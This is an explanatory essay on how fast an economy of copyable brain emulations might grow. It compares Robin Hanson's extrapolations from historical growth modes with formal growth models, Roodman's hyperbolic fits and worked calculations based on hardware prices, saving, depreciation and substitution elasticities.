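# How fast would an economy of copyable emulated workers grow?

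## What is an emulation economy, and how fast is it predicted to grow?

An emulation economy is a hypothetical economy in which computer models of particular human brains do most of the work that people do today. Scanning a brain and running it on a computer, often called "uploading", has long been a staple of science fiction and futurism. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, has studied since the 1990s how the technology would affect wages, population and growth, most fully in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The world's output now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson expects an economy of emulated workers to double about every month, possibly faster. He reached that estimate by quite different reasoning from his formal growth model, which gives a doubling time of about 18 months with inputs he chose to be cautious.

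### Emulations as workers

An emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In a talk that shares the book's title, Hanson compares making one to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same, or can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one and run the old program unchanged, without understanding it. Brain emulation takes the second approach. It requires cheap, fast parallel computers, scans fine enough to show each cell's type and connections, and models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson thought none of these was good enough yet, but guessed that all of them could be within roughly a century.

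With a good enough model, someone could connect the em to eyes, ears and a mouth, talk to it and ask it to do a job. Hanson sets aside whether the em would be conscious, or the same person as the original. The growth argument depends only on the em doing the work.

An em is also a computer file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can make a second worker with the same memories, skills and habits, and the two diverge from then on. Hanson assumes that owners can copy the file, switch it on or off, erase it and change its speed, but do little else with it, because brains remain too poorly understood to edit or merge. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he guessed that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less.

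Each human worker, by contrast, takes about two decades to raise and train. At the 1.5% yearly population growth in Hanson's model, the population takes 46 years to double. Factories can make ordinary machines quickly, but most machines need people to run them, repair them and decide what to make with them. If the number of people stays the same, each additional machine adds less output than the last, which economists call diminishing returns to capital.

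Ems can be supplied as quickly as machines and can do the same range of jobs as people. An employer could train a few ems intensively, then copy the best one, spreading the cost of training over every copy. One of Hanson's examples is a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. Each day the plumber split into a thousand copies, each copy did one two-hour job, and only one copy continued to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, though the copies together spent over 99% of their time working.

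Emulated labour is *accumulable*, meaning that investment can increase it as it increases the stock of machines, without waiting for people to grow up. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog, bases its case on this. Hanson writes that factories today can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the number of workers grows far more slowly, so most growth has to come from innovation. If factories could make the workers too, the economy could grow by simply making more of everything. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes the same feedback loop for advanced AI in general, in which more capital yields more output, part of the output becomes more capital, and a shortage of people no longer reduces the gain from each round.

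Hanson describes ems that run a thousand times faster than people, but he counts it as a myth that their speed explains the economy's growth. The hardware cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed and does a comparable amount of work.

The forecasts concern total output, which can grow fast without each worker getting richer. Cheap copying drives the wage down towards the cost of the hardware and energy that an em needs, and Hanson expects the number of ems to grow faster than output.

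### The vocabulary of growth

That total is usually measured as *world product*, the market value of everything produced in the world in a year. Estimating it for the distant past takes a good deal of judgement. Hanson uses a long series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who multiplied output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for goods that did not exist before then. This adds two doublings over two centuries, and DeLong (1998) calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

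The *doubling time* is how long output takes to double. It equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate, so an economy growing at 4.6% a year doubles in 15 years. The figures in the table use this formula and a 52-week year.

| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate per year | Output after one year, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 4.6% | 1.05 |
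| 18 months | 46% | 1.59 |
| 1 month | 832% | 4,096 |
| 1 week | about 3,600% | about 4.5 quadrillion |

The growth rates in these rows differ more than the doubling times suggest. An economy that doubles every 18 months is 59% larger after a year, while one that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large. The literature often uses *explosive growth* for anything above 30% a year, which means doubling in about 2.6 years. Even Hanson's slow figure exceeds that rate.

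To get from copyable workers to a growth rate, economists use a *production function*, a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology in use. A common simple version is

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings and the like) and A is the level of technology. In a competitive economy the exponent α is also the *labour share*, the fraction of income that goes to wages, and the rest is the *capital share*. Hanson's 2008 article puts the labour share at about two-thirds in rich countries. With that value, doubling the capital and leaving labour alone raises output by only 26%, whereas doubling both doubles it. This is diminishing returns in numbers, and it shows why the slow growth of the human workforce matters so much.

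Capital grows through *saving*, the part of output that people invest instead of consuming, and shrinks through *depreciation*, as things wear out or become obsolete. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of its output, an *output-capital ratio* of one-third. If people save a quarter of output, they add about 8% to the capital stock each year, and if 5% of the stock depreciates each year, it grows by about 3%. An economy that doubles monthly would need very different numbers.

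The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. A haulage firm with one driver for each truck gains almost nothing from another truck until it hires another driver, so the elasticity between trucks and drivers is close to zero. The elasticity between two brands of truck is very high. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits how much the others can add to output, and when it is exactly 1, the formula above applies. Hanson treats an em as a nearly perfect substitute for a person within any one job, but different jobs complement one another. Better design work, for example, makes good sales work worth more. Growth therefore depends on whether ems can do nearly all jobs or only many of them.

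### The forecasts

Hanson's figures date from 1998 onwards, and he reached them in two main ways. One was to extrapolate from history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided the past two million years into *growth modes*, long eras such as farming or industry in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval. He then estimated how fast the next mode would grow if the next jump in growth rate resembled the earlier ones. He revised the paper several times. An early result appears in the short announcement *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), and a later one in his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) forwarded to a mailing list.

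The other approach is a formal growth model. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) starts with a standard production function and adds machines that can take over human jobs and computers that keep getting cheaper. The model covers any machine that can replace human labour, including uploads.

| Date | Predicted doubling time | Method |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Extrapolation (Hanson's announcement) |
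| September 1998 | 18 months; under 6 months with input shares 20% larger; 27 months if some jobs stay human | Growth model (Hanson) |
| May 2000 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks; 0.05 to 4 years from an alternative curve | Extrapolation (Hanson's revised text) |
| December 2000 | "Days, not years" | Extrapolation (Hanson's abstract to a later version) |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Extrapolation (essay forwarded by Finney) |
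| 2008 | A week to a month | Extrapolation from two past speed-ups (IEEE Spectrum) |
| 2016 | About a month, or every few weeks | Historical trend, plus the time factories need to duplicate themselves (Hanson) |

The methods' results differ by far more than a factor of ten. Eighteen months is 18 times as long as a month and 34 to 60 times as long as the May 2000 figures.

The shortest predicted doubling times are calculated from estimates of population and output going back to two million BC, not from a model of emulations. The calculation would give the same answer if the next growth mode came from nanotechnology or from something nobody has thought of. Hanson offers emulation as a candidate cause. In the 2004 essay, he grants that a forecast of doubling every week or two is hard to take seriously without some account of how it could happen, and then proposes machines that do human work.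 In the December 2000 abstract, he writes cautiously that history "weakly suggests" such a mode.

Hanson's growth estimates tend to be lower when he discusses mechanisms. The 2008 article gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth: they are quicker to make than people, their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a larger computer industry would innovate faster. Hanson gives a figure only for the first, saying that being able to make workers as needed "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". That would shorten a 15-year doubling time to about four to eight years. He claims that the three effects together would produce doubling times much shorter than any in history, but doesn't say how short.

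That article's headline range also doesn't match its stated inputs. Hanson says that past transitions sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, so an economy that now doubles in 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Dividing the actual doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a slower range of three weeks to three months. The published range fits better with a starting point of about six years, which his 2000 paper gives as the doubling time of the industrial mode once it has fully arrived.

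The extrapolated figure has also changed. In the growth-model paper, Hanson defended his 18-month estimate by pointing out that the historical projection then had a median of one to two years. By May 2000, his preferred version of that projection gave about two weeks, so the two methods no longer agreed.

Hanson's 2016 estimate rests on a second argument besides the history. If factories can duplicate their own mass in weeks or months, and can also make the workers, then perhaps the whole economy can double about that fast. Hanson's blog post links this to an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital, without diminishing returns. The 2004 essay likewise claims that simple growth models easily allow a doubling time of "a month, a week, or even less". But the answer such a model gives depends almost entirely on the production speed the modeller assumes, so the claim is only as reliable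 as the evidence about factories. The 18-month model keeps some diminishing returns even when machines do all the work, and its growth rate depends heavily on how fast computers get cheaper.

A more recent calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is near the slower end. It uses US input-output data, which record what each industry buys from the others, and estimates that a fully automated economy with no other technical progress would double in about a year, or in around two years at moderate saving rates.

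Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, again based on the pattern of earlier eras, and declines to say what would follow. That would be a long time for the typical em, which in his scenario runs at about a thousand times human speed and so would experience about a thousand years in each calendar year. The estimate of a year or two also assumes fast growth. If output doubles every month, it doubles 24 times in two years and rises almost 17 million times. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, puts the increase at thousands to perhaps billions of times. If output doubles every 18 months, it doubles little more than once in two years, and the ten or so doublings that Hanson counts for industry up to 2008 would take 15 years.

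In a brief assessment of the book for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He does not estimate how much any of them would slow growth. Taken literally, his claim rules out the monthly doubling but not the 18-month one.

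## What do earlier jumps in growth say about the next one?

Caplan objects that any real process of growth would meet bottlenecks. Hanson's shortest doubling times are extrapolated from history, so they depend instead on the choice of curve, rough figures for the distant past, and the assumption that two or three earlier jumps are a guide to the next.

### The growth modes

In the May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, most of them from DeLong's series. For dates before 10,000 BC, he substituted two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. Consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history, so the early part of the series mostly measures population.

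Hanson first described this history as a sum of terms, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice and still overtake the others, after which the whole economy grows at that term's rate. He needed four terms for a good fit. Three correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other, with a doubling time of 58 years, dominates only from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson suspected that it was needed only to make the model's industrial revolution gradual enough.

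He therefore tried a second formula, a constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES combination, which needs only three terms. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the two add. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to zero stretches it over a very long time. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson takes the high value to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, and the low value to mean that farming and industry helped each other.

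| Mode | Doubling time, CES fit | Dominant from | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

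The first row shows the growth of the largest animal brains, not output. Hanson added it as a reference point because an economy like ours couldn't begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is consistent with the world never having doubled its output that fast. While one mode gives way to another, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and because a is only 0.094, the weights shift slowly. Industry reaches half the weight in 2020. For 1975, the same formula gives industry a weight of about 39%, growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years, close to what happened. Industry's weight would not reach 90% until about 2234.

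### From past speed-ups to a forecast

In the CES fit, output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting. If the next mode brings the same speed-up, the doubling time will fall from industry's 6.3 years to 1.3 weeks. The table shows the result for each earlier speed-up under both fits.

| Earlier speed-up | Factor, CES fit | Next doubling time | Factor, simple sum | Next doubling time |
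|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size to hunting | 152 | 2.1 weeks | 148 | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks | 267 | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks | – | – |
| Farming to the unnamed mode | – | – | 15 | 1 year |
| Unnamed mode to industry | – | – | 3.9 | 4 years |

The three CES results agree closely, and Hanson remarked on how precise an estimate they suggest. The agreement depends on treating the industrial revolution as a single jump by a factor of 144. The simple sum splits it into two smaller steps, and the next mode could then double as slowly as every four years, about 160 times as long as the shortest CES figure. Hanson prefers the CES fit, but its average error is only slightly lower, at 1.7% against 1.8%, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Even if all 54 data points are accurate, they give little reason to rule out a four-year doubling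 time.

The CES forecast also depends on its starting growth rate, which, by its own formula, the world would not approach for another two centuries. If we start from the observed doubling time of 15 years instead, the same three factors give a new doubling time of about three to five and a half weeks.

Forecasting the date of the next jump works less well. Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies world product by a similar amount before the next one replaces it. In the CES fit, hunting produced 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, but industry had already produced more than 9.2, so the projected dates for the next mode, 1976 and 1996, had passed when he wrote. Substituting the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2072. Counting only the doublings that a mode achieves while it dominates gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. The simple sum gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

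Hanson also refitted both curves using only the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. World product in his series rose by a factor of 37. The simple sum predicted a factor of 35. The CES fit predicted 22, mainly because it put industry's dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020. The CES estimate of industry's eventual doubling time barely moved, from 6.4 to 6.3 years, and Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. This is a fair check on how well the curves follow a transition already under way, but it can't check the forecast of a new jump, because none took place in the twentieth century.

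The CES fit overestimates growth in the years since then. Its formula implies growth of 5.0% a year in 2000 rising to 5.5% in 2019, enough to multiply output by 2.7. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that world product doubled over those years. Allowing for new kinds of goods at the rate DeLong used raises the actual increase only to a factor of about 2.3.

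### How good are the figures?

What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets of world population and calls the method behind all of them educated guess-work. The datasets rarely differ by more than 30%, but as Roodman points out, researchers have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, gives uncertainties of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

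Roodman found problems with both of the early population figures that Hanson substituted. The estimate for two million BC comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, who may have been a small part of the population at the time. The figure of half a million for 750,000 BC appears to be an arithmetic error. Its source multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which should give nearly ten million. When Roodman wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had published the figure in 1984, Weiss readily agreed that there was probably an error.

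The effect on the forecast depends on which population figures replace Hanson's. Roodman's own series has 125,000 people in one million BC and about four million in 10,000 BC, which is five doublings in 990,000 years, or one every 198,000 years. Hanson's figure is 224,000. The hunting mode's average growth rate is therefore similar in both sources, but its growth may not have been steady. If ten million people lived in 750,000 BC, the population was larger then than at the start of farming, and hunting was not a mode of constant growth.

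Output per person adds a separate uncertainty. DeLong noticed that higher income accompanied faster population growth between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, and he used that relationship to estimate incomes back to a million BC. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when incomes were escaping from subsistence, which makes it a doubtful guide to the much longer period when they were not. He also compares DeLong's results with later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison has income per person falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000 and then rising by a quarter by 1500, whereas DeLong's method gives a substantial rise in the first period and almost none in the second.

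### Continuous acceleration

Hanson's modes are one way to describe a growth rate that has risen over time. Another is to suppose that growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets bigger. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history more output allowed more people. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around this feedback in 1993 and fitted it to population estimates going back a million years. In its simplest form,

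growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is the size of the economy (or the population) and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is *hyperbolic*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one takes 20 years, the next takes under 14, and an endless series of them fits into 63 years. The formula then has output reaching infinity on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who applied it to population in 1960, arrived at Friday 13 November 2026.

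Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his data and rejected it. It reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, more than five times that of his own curves. But the comparison favours his curves, since a sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has three. He also had no explicit model of the errors, so it's hard to say how much better a fit must be before it counts as evidence.

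Roodman built such a model, adding random shocks at every moment so that an epidemic or a lucky invention early on can shift the whole later path, and estimated the probability of each possible history. In his preferred version, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date of the explosion is 2047. The median ranges from 2041 to 2060 depending on which data are included. He doesn't expect infinite output, which physics forbids. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as accelerate, for example by exhausting natural resources.

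His model also underestimates growth between 1820 and 1913 and overestimates growth since 1960 when it is fitted to earlier data. Someone who believes in separate growth modes would expect both the burst and the levelling-off. Roodman's paper was posted as a preprint in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and uses data only to 2019.

Growth is steady within a growth mode, so an economy of copied workers might double its output every month for many doublings in a row. If growth is hyperbolic instead, the doubling time would keep shrinking, for example from a month to a week. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Hanson expects each mode to be much shorter than the last. Roodman observes that if Hanson had extended his reasoning to a series of further modes, output would also have reached infinity in a finite time.

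### Can the record decide between them?

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the record supports either account well. He tested the strict claim that the growth rate has been proportional to the size of the economy (a B of 1). Using population estimates up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1 but includes zero, the steady exponential growth that Hanson's farming mode requires. Garfinkel gives this result little weight because the data are so poor.

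Rejecting a B of 1 doesn't rule out the hyperbolic account, since any value above zero eventually produces an explosion, and Roodman's 0.55 is just outside Garfinkel's range. Garfinkel also doubts Hanson's clean exponentials. He suspects that growth within each era was messy, and that the conditions of the time kept it below a rough ceiling. For example, foragers could accumulate little capital, and farming societies depended on plants and muscles for energy.

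Whether farming was a growth mode, as Hanson proposes, or a stretch of a rising hyperbola may depend on how many people were alive in the year 1, and the estimates are unreliable. Suppose that output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same pace, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times between 10,000 BC and the year 1. The usual population estimates give about 75 times, so growth must have accelerated during the farming era, which favours the hyperbola. But if output only doubled between the years 1 and 1700, the same calculation gives about 59 times, which is close to the estimates and favours Hanson. HYDE's margins of error for the years 1 and 1700 are together wide enough to allow either increase.

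Modern data are far better, and they raise a difficulty for both accounts. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, grows by a constant amount each year rather than by the constant percentage economists usually assume. US productivity since 1947 has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level, so the growth rate has fallen from 2.5% to around 1%. When they fitted both patterns to the years up to 1983, constant growth in amount came close to predicting later productivity, while constant percentage growth predicted too much. They found the same in most of the 23 countries they studied, where ten-year forecasts that assumed constant percentage growth had errors 30% to 60% larger than those that assumed a constant amount.

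A feedback from size to faster growth should have appeared in these figures, but it has not for 90 years. The figures do contain jumps, though. Productivity at the technological frontier seems to have risen in a straight line from 1650 to 1830, more steeply from 1830 to 1930, and more steeply again since. In the US, the yearly increment rose about three and a half times around 1930. The pattern therefore has steps, as Hanson's does, but percentage growth slows during each step, and the 1930 jump was far smaller than a factor of 144.

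The finding is evidence against expecting faster innovation just because the economy is larger, but it is less informative about an economy that can grow by manufacturing its own workers.

### Forecasting without a cause

Hanson replies to readers who find a two-week doubling time fantastic that a correct forecast would have seemed just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. His own numbers lend some support to this. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed that the farming era would continue would have predicted a doubling time of 909 years. One who applied the two earlier speed-ups would have predicted between 3.7 and 6 years. World product now doubles about every 15 years, so the extrapolation would have been wrong by a factor of up to four and the assumption of no change by a factor of 60. This is the best argument for using the pattern, but it rests on a single success and assumes the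 forecaster had figures that nobody had in 1700.

Hanson also says that the forecast holds only if a faster mode is possible and the next transition resembles the earlier ones. He offers a partial reason to think a faster mode is possible, which is that some ways of growing may only work once an economy is large, dense or advanced enough. That would explain why modes arrive late, but not why each should be a hundred or more times faster than the last. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, finds no strong reason for the modes to follow a regular pattern, but treats Hanson's figures as a reasonable best guess if they do.

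A weaker claim holds up despite most of these doubts. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argues that growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. This argument doesn't depend on Hanson's curves or Roodman's, but it gives no doubling time, so it offers no basis for choosing between two weeks and four years.

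Hanson's account suggests where to look for a cause. If a new mode begins as a small part of the old economy, that part should already be growing at about its eventual speed. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. In 2000 Hanson's example of a fast-growing process was computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades. He warned that such processes nearly always slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy. Hardware also grows far more slowly than his two-week doubling time would require. But the lack of a faster candidate is weak evidence against such a fast jump, because a sector that doubled every two weeks could grow from a billionth of the world economy to the size of the whole in about 60 weeks, leaving little chance to notice it in advance. Hanson's case for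 emulations as the cause therefore has to rest on how they would change production.

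## How much faster can output grow when workers are built like machines?

The effect of copying is easiest to see in an economy where computers get no cheaper and nobody invents anything, but investors can buy workers as they now buy machines.

At present, people can buy more machines but not more workers. With a capital share of one-third, each doubling of capital alone adds only 26% to output, so ten doublings would multiply capital by 1,024 and output by about ten. Growth would stop long before that, because the cost of replacing worn-out capital rises in proportion to the capital stock, while output rises more slowly. Starting from rough US figures of $170,000 of output and $450,000 of capital per worker, if people saved half of output and 10% of capital wore out each year, growth would end once capital reached 2.6 times its initial level and output had risen by 37%. If the workforce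 doubled along with capital, ten doublings would multiply output by 1,024, and nothing in the formula would stop growth.

### Counting workers as capital

The economists Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe artificial labour as "labour-like in production but capital-like in accumulation". The production function can express both halves of that description. Let c be the price of the hardware that does one average person's work, and let W be the value of all capital, workers' hardware included. If investors put a fraction x of W into workers and the rest into tools, buildings and other machines, the economy has xW/c workers, and output is

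Y = A × (xW/c)^α × ((1−x)W)^(1−α)

The two exponents on W add up to 1, so output is proportional to total capital. Investors get the most output per dollar by setting x equal to α, which means spending two-thirds of their money on workers and one-third on everything else. The output-capital ratio is then

Y/W = A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) / c^α

Nothing on the right-hand side changes as the economy gets bigger. If people save a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, then

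growth rate = s × Y/W − δ

This is the ordinary rule for how fast capital grows, and here it also gives the growth rate of output because the two rise together. It assumes that ems already far outnumber human workers.

Investors might begin building ems well before ems could speed up growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) work out when building a robot first becomes more profitable than giving existing workers more equipment. With a capital share of one-third, that happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. On the US figures, an em would be worth building if it cost less than $900,000. But if people save half of output and 10% of capital wears out each year, the growth rule gives sustained growth only if hardware costs less than about $450,000 per worker, and 30% annual growth only below about $56,000.

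### A worked example

The US figures imply a technology level A of about 2,218, since 2,218 × 450,000^(1/3) is 170,000. If hardware costs $10,000 per worker, the output-capital ratio is 2.53, so a dollar of capital produces $2.53 of output a year, compared with 38 cents today. Half of 2.53, minus 0.10 for depreciation, gives a growth rate of 116% a year, which doubles output in about seven months. The table shows the same calculation for three hardware prices.

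| Hardware price per worker | Output-capital ratio | Doubling time | Other capital per worker | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.54 | 4 years | $50,000 | $82,000 |
| $10,000 | 2.5 | 7 months | $5,000 | $38,000 |
| $1,000 | 11.7 | 6 weeks | $500 | $18,000 |

Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that making workers as needed could double or quadruple growth rates. Those increases correspond to hardware prices of roughly $170,000 and $95,000 per worker, respectively. He also guessed that the millionth copy would cost thousands of dollars or less, and at that price growth would be far faster. The price of a worker therefore matters more to growth than the fact that investors can buy one.

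The starting figures are accurate enough for this estimate. US output was $29 trillion in 2024, or about $176,000 for each of 165 million workers. FRED's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025) puts private fixed assets at $70.3 trillion at the end of that year, or $426,000 per worker. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) gives a broader total of $91.5 trillion, or $555,000 per worker. Using the broader figure lengthens the four-year doubling time only to about four and a half years.

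Saving makes a bigger difference. Half of output is a very high saving rate. At 20%, an economy with workers costing $100,000 would grow less than 1% a year, and the other two doubling times would lengthen to 1.7 years and 16 weeks. The saving rate may also change as machines take over. Edhan and Hellman point out that automation can shrink wages, and with them the savings that pay for more automation. In their model, automation becomes self-sustaining once savings from capital and artificial labour income cover the necessary investment. In an economy made up mostly of ems, nearly all income goes to the owners of hardware and other capital or to the ems themselves, so s depends mainly on how much those owners and ems choose to save.

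The 10% depreciation rate is probably too low for computers. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses 10% for AI capital, but *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that a chip lasts three years, which means losing about a third of the stock each year.

The table also leaves out electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote the paper at the research group Epoch AI, allow $30,000 for a chip's energy over its three-year life. By their estimates one chip does the work of 1.6 human brains, so power costs about $6,250 per worker per year. That is a cautious allowance, since a chip that draws 700 watts uses about $600 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

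With this power bill, hardware that lasts three years, and investors free to adjust their mix of workers and tools, the doubling times become 23 years, 10 months and 10 weeks. Workers at $100,000 no longer speed up growth, mostly because their hardware wears out quickly. The cheaper workers are much less affected because they produce output worth several times their price every year.

### Workers with almost no tools

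If a worker costs $1,000, the formula gives each one only $500 of other capital, one nine-hundredth of the present amount. Part of that drop is harmless, because structures make up 80% of the capital that the Federal Reserve counts, and they include homes, which software workers hardly need. But equipment alone now comes to about $65,000 per worker. An em that writes contracts might manage with $500 of equipment, but one that repairs pipes could have hand tools but not a van, and the $1,000 would also have to pay for its body.

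The result looks so good because the Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between workers and tools, so more workers can always make up for missing equipment. The evidence points to a lower value. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than 1, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of US estimates that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. The next table repeats the original calculation, with half of output saved and 10% depreciation, using functions with these elasticities fitted to the same US figures.

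| Hardware price per worker | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.87 | Elasticity 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4 years | 4.5 years | 7 years |
| $10,000 | 7 months | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| $1,000 | 6 weeks | 13 weeks | 2.1 years |

With an elasticity of 0.45, cheaper hardware soon stops speeding up growth. Even if workers cost nothing, a dollar of tools could produce at most 93 cents of output a year, and the economy would take 1.9 years to double. That would still be explosive growth by the usual definition, but far slower than doubling every month.

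These estimates describe modest changes around the present mix of workers and equipment. Nobody has measured what happens when each worker has a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual tools, and firms might find ways to work with so few. Still, output could double in weeks only if workers can replace tools more easily than the US estimates suggest, even when tools are that scarce.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's digital workers

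Erdil and Besiroglu did a similar calculation for AI systems that can replace human workers. They set labour's exponent at 0.7, fitted the function to US output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers in 2019, and held both technology and hardware prices constant. Leaving out depreciation, they found a growth rate of about

1,262 × s / c^0.7

For growth to exceed 30% a year, c must be below about $150,000 × s^(10/7).

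To estimate c, they took a best guess from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 basic operations per second. At their estimate of 2023 computing prices, a digital worker would then cost about $15,000. With a saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, output would grow 30% a year and double in a little over two years. Saving half of output would cut the doubling time to 11 months.

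Erdil and Besiroglu's own inputs make fast growth harder to reach than this suggests. The chip in their example costs $30,000 and, at 40% utilisation, does 1.6 × 10^15 operations per second. The hardware for one worker therefore costs nearly $19,000, and three years of energy bring the total to $37,500. At that price the necessary saving rate is about 38%. Depreciation matters even more. If chips last three years and other capital loses 10% of its value a year, a 20% saving rate and $15,000 workers produce growth of only about 4% to 6%. They acknowledge that depreciation of 30% a year would raise the necessary saving rate to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

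The estimate of the brain's computation is even less certain. Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^16 operations per second makes each worker ten times as expensive and cuts growth to about 6% before depreciation, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would then be unlikely at 2023 prices. An emulation may need more computation than the AI systems they had in mind, because it has to model the brain's cells, however wasteful that is, while Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match what the brain can do. If an emulation took 10^17 operations per second, a worker would cost $1.5 million at the same prices, and copying would add only about 1% a year before depreciation.

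Robot bodies add to the price too. Erdil and Besiroglu leave this cost out, but mention that industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000 each. An em that needs such a robot is in the slowest row of both tables, however cheap its computer is.

Growth could also be faster because hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and because owners can copy the best worker instead of hiring an average one. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the calculation as evidence that explosive growth is plausible, but say they do not strongly endorse its conclusions because it simplifies so much.

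They also checked whether investment delays would greatly slow growth. In their model, savings turn into working capital gradually, as when a factory takes time to build. They found that a moderate delay reduces growth only slightly. That holds when growth is near 30% a year, but not when output doubles in weeks. Adding an average delay of one year to the worked example lengthens the four-year doubling time to five years and the seven-month one to a little over a year. The six-week doubling time more than triples, to 19 weeks. Monthly doubling therefore requires factories to be built and running within weeks.

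Computing power alone has grown at roughly the required pace. According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, and by early 2026 it could have run about 10 million workers at 10^15 operations per second each. But part of that growth came from better chips, which the calculations here exclude, and information-processing equipment takes less than 2% of US output. A small industry can expand quickly by drawing money, power and skilled people from the rest of the economy, but the growth rule requires everything to expand at that pace, including tools, buildings and power stations.

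### What has to replace what

Growth in an em economy depends on how easily ems can substitute for human workers and how easily workers and tools can substitute for each other. If ems are poor substitutes for people, human labor remains the scarce input. A low elasticity of substitution between workers and tools slows growth but doesn't stop it, because investors can buy more ems as well as more tools.

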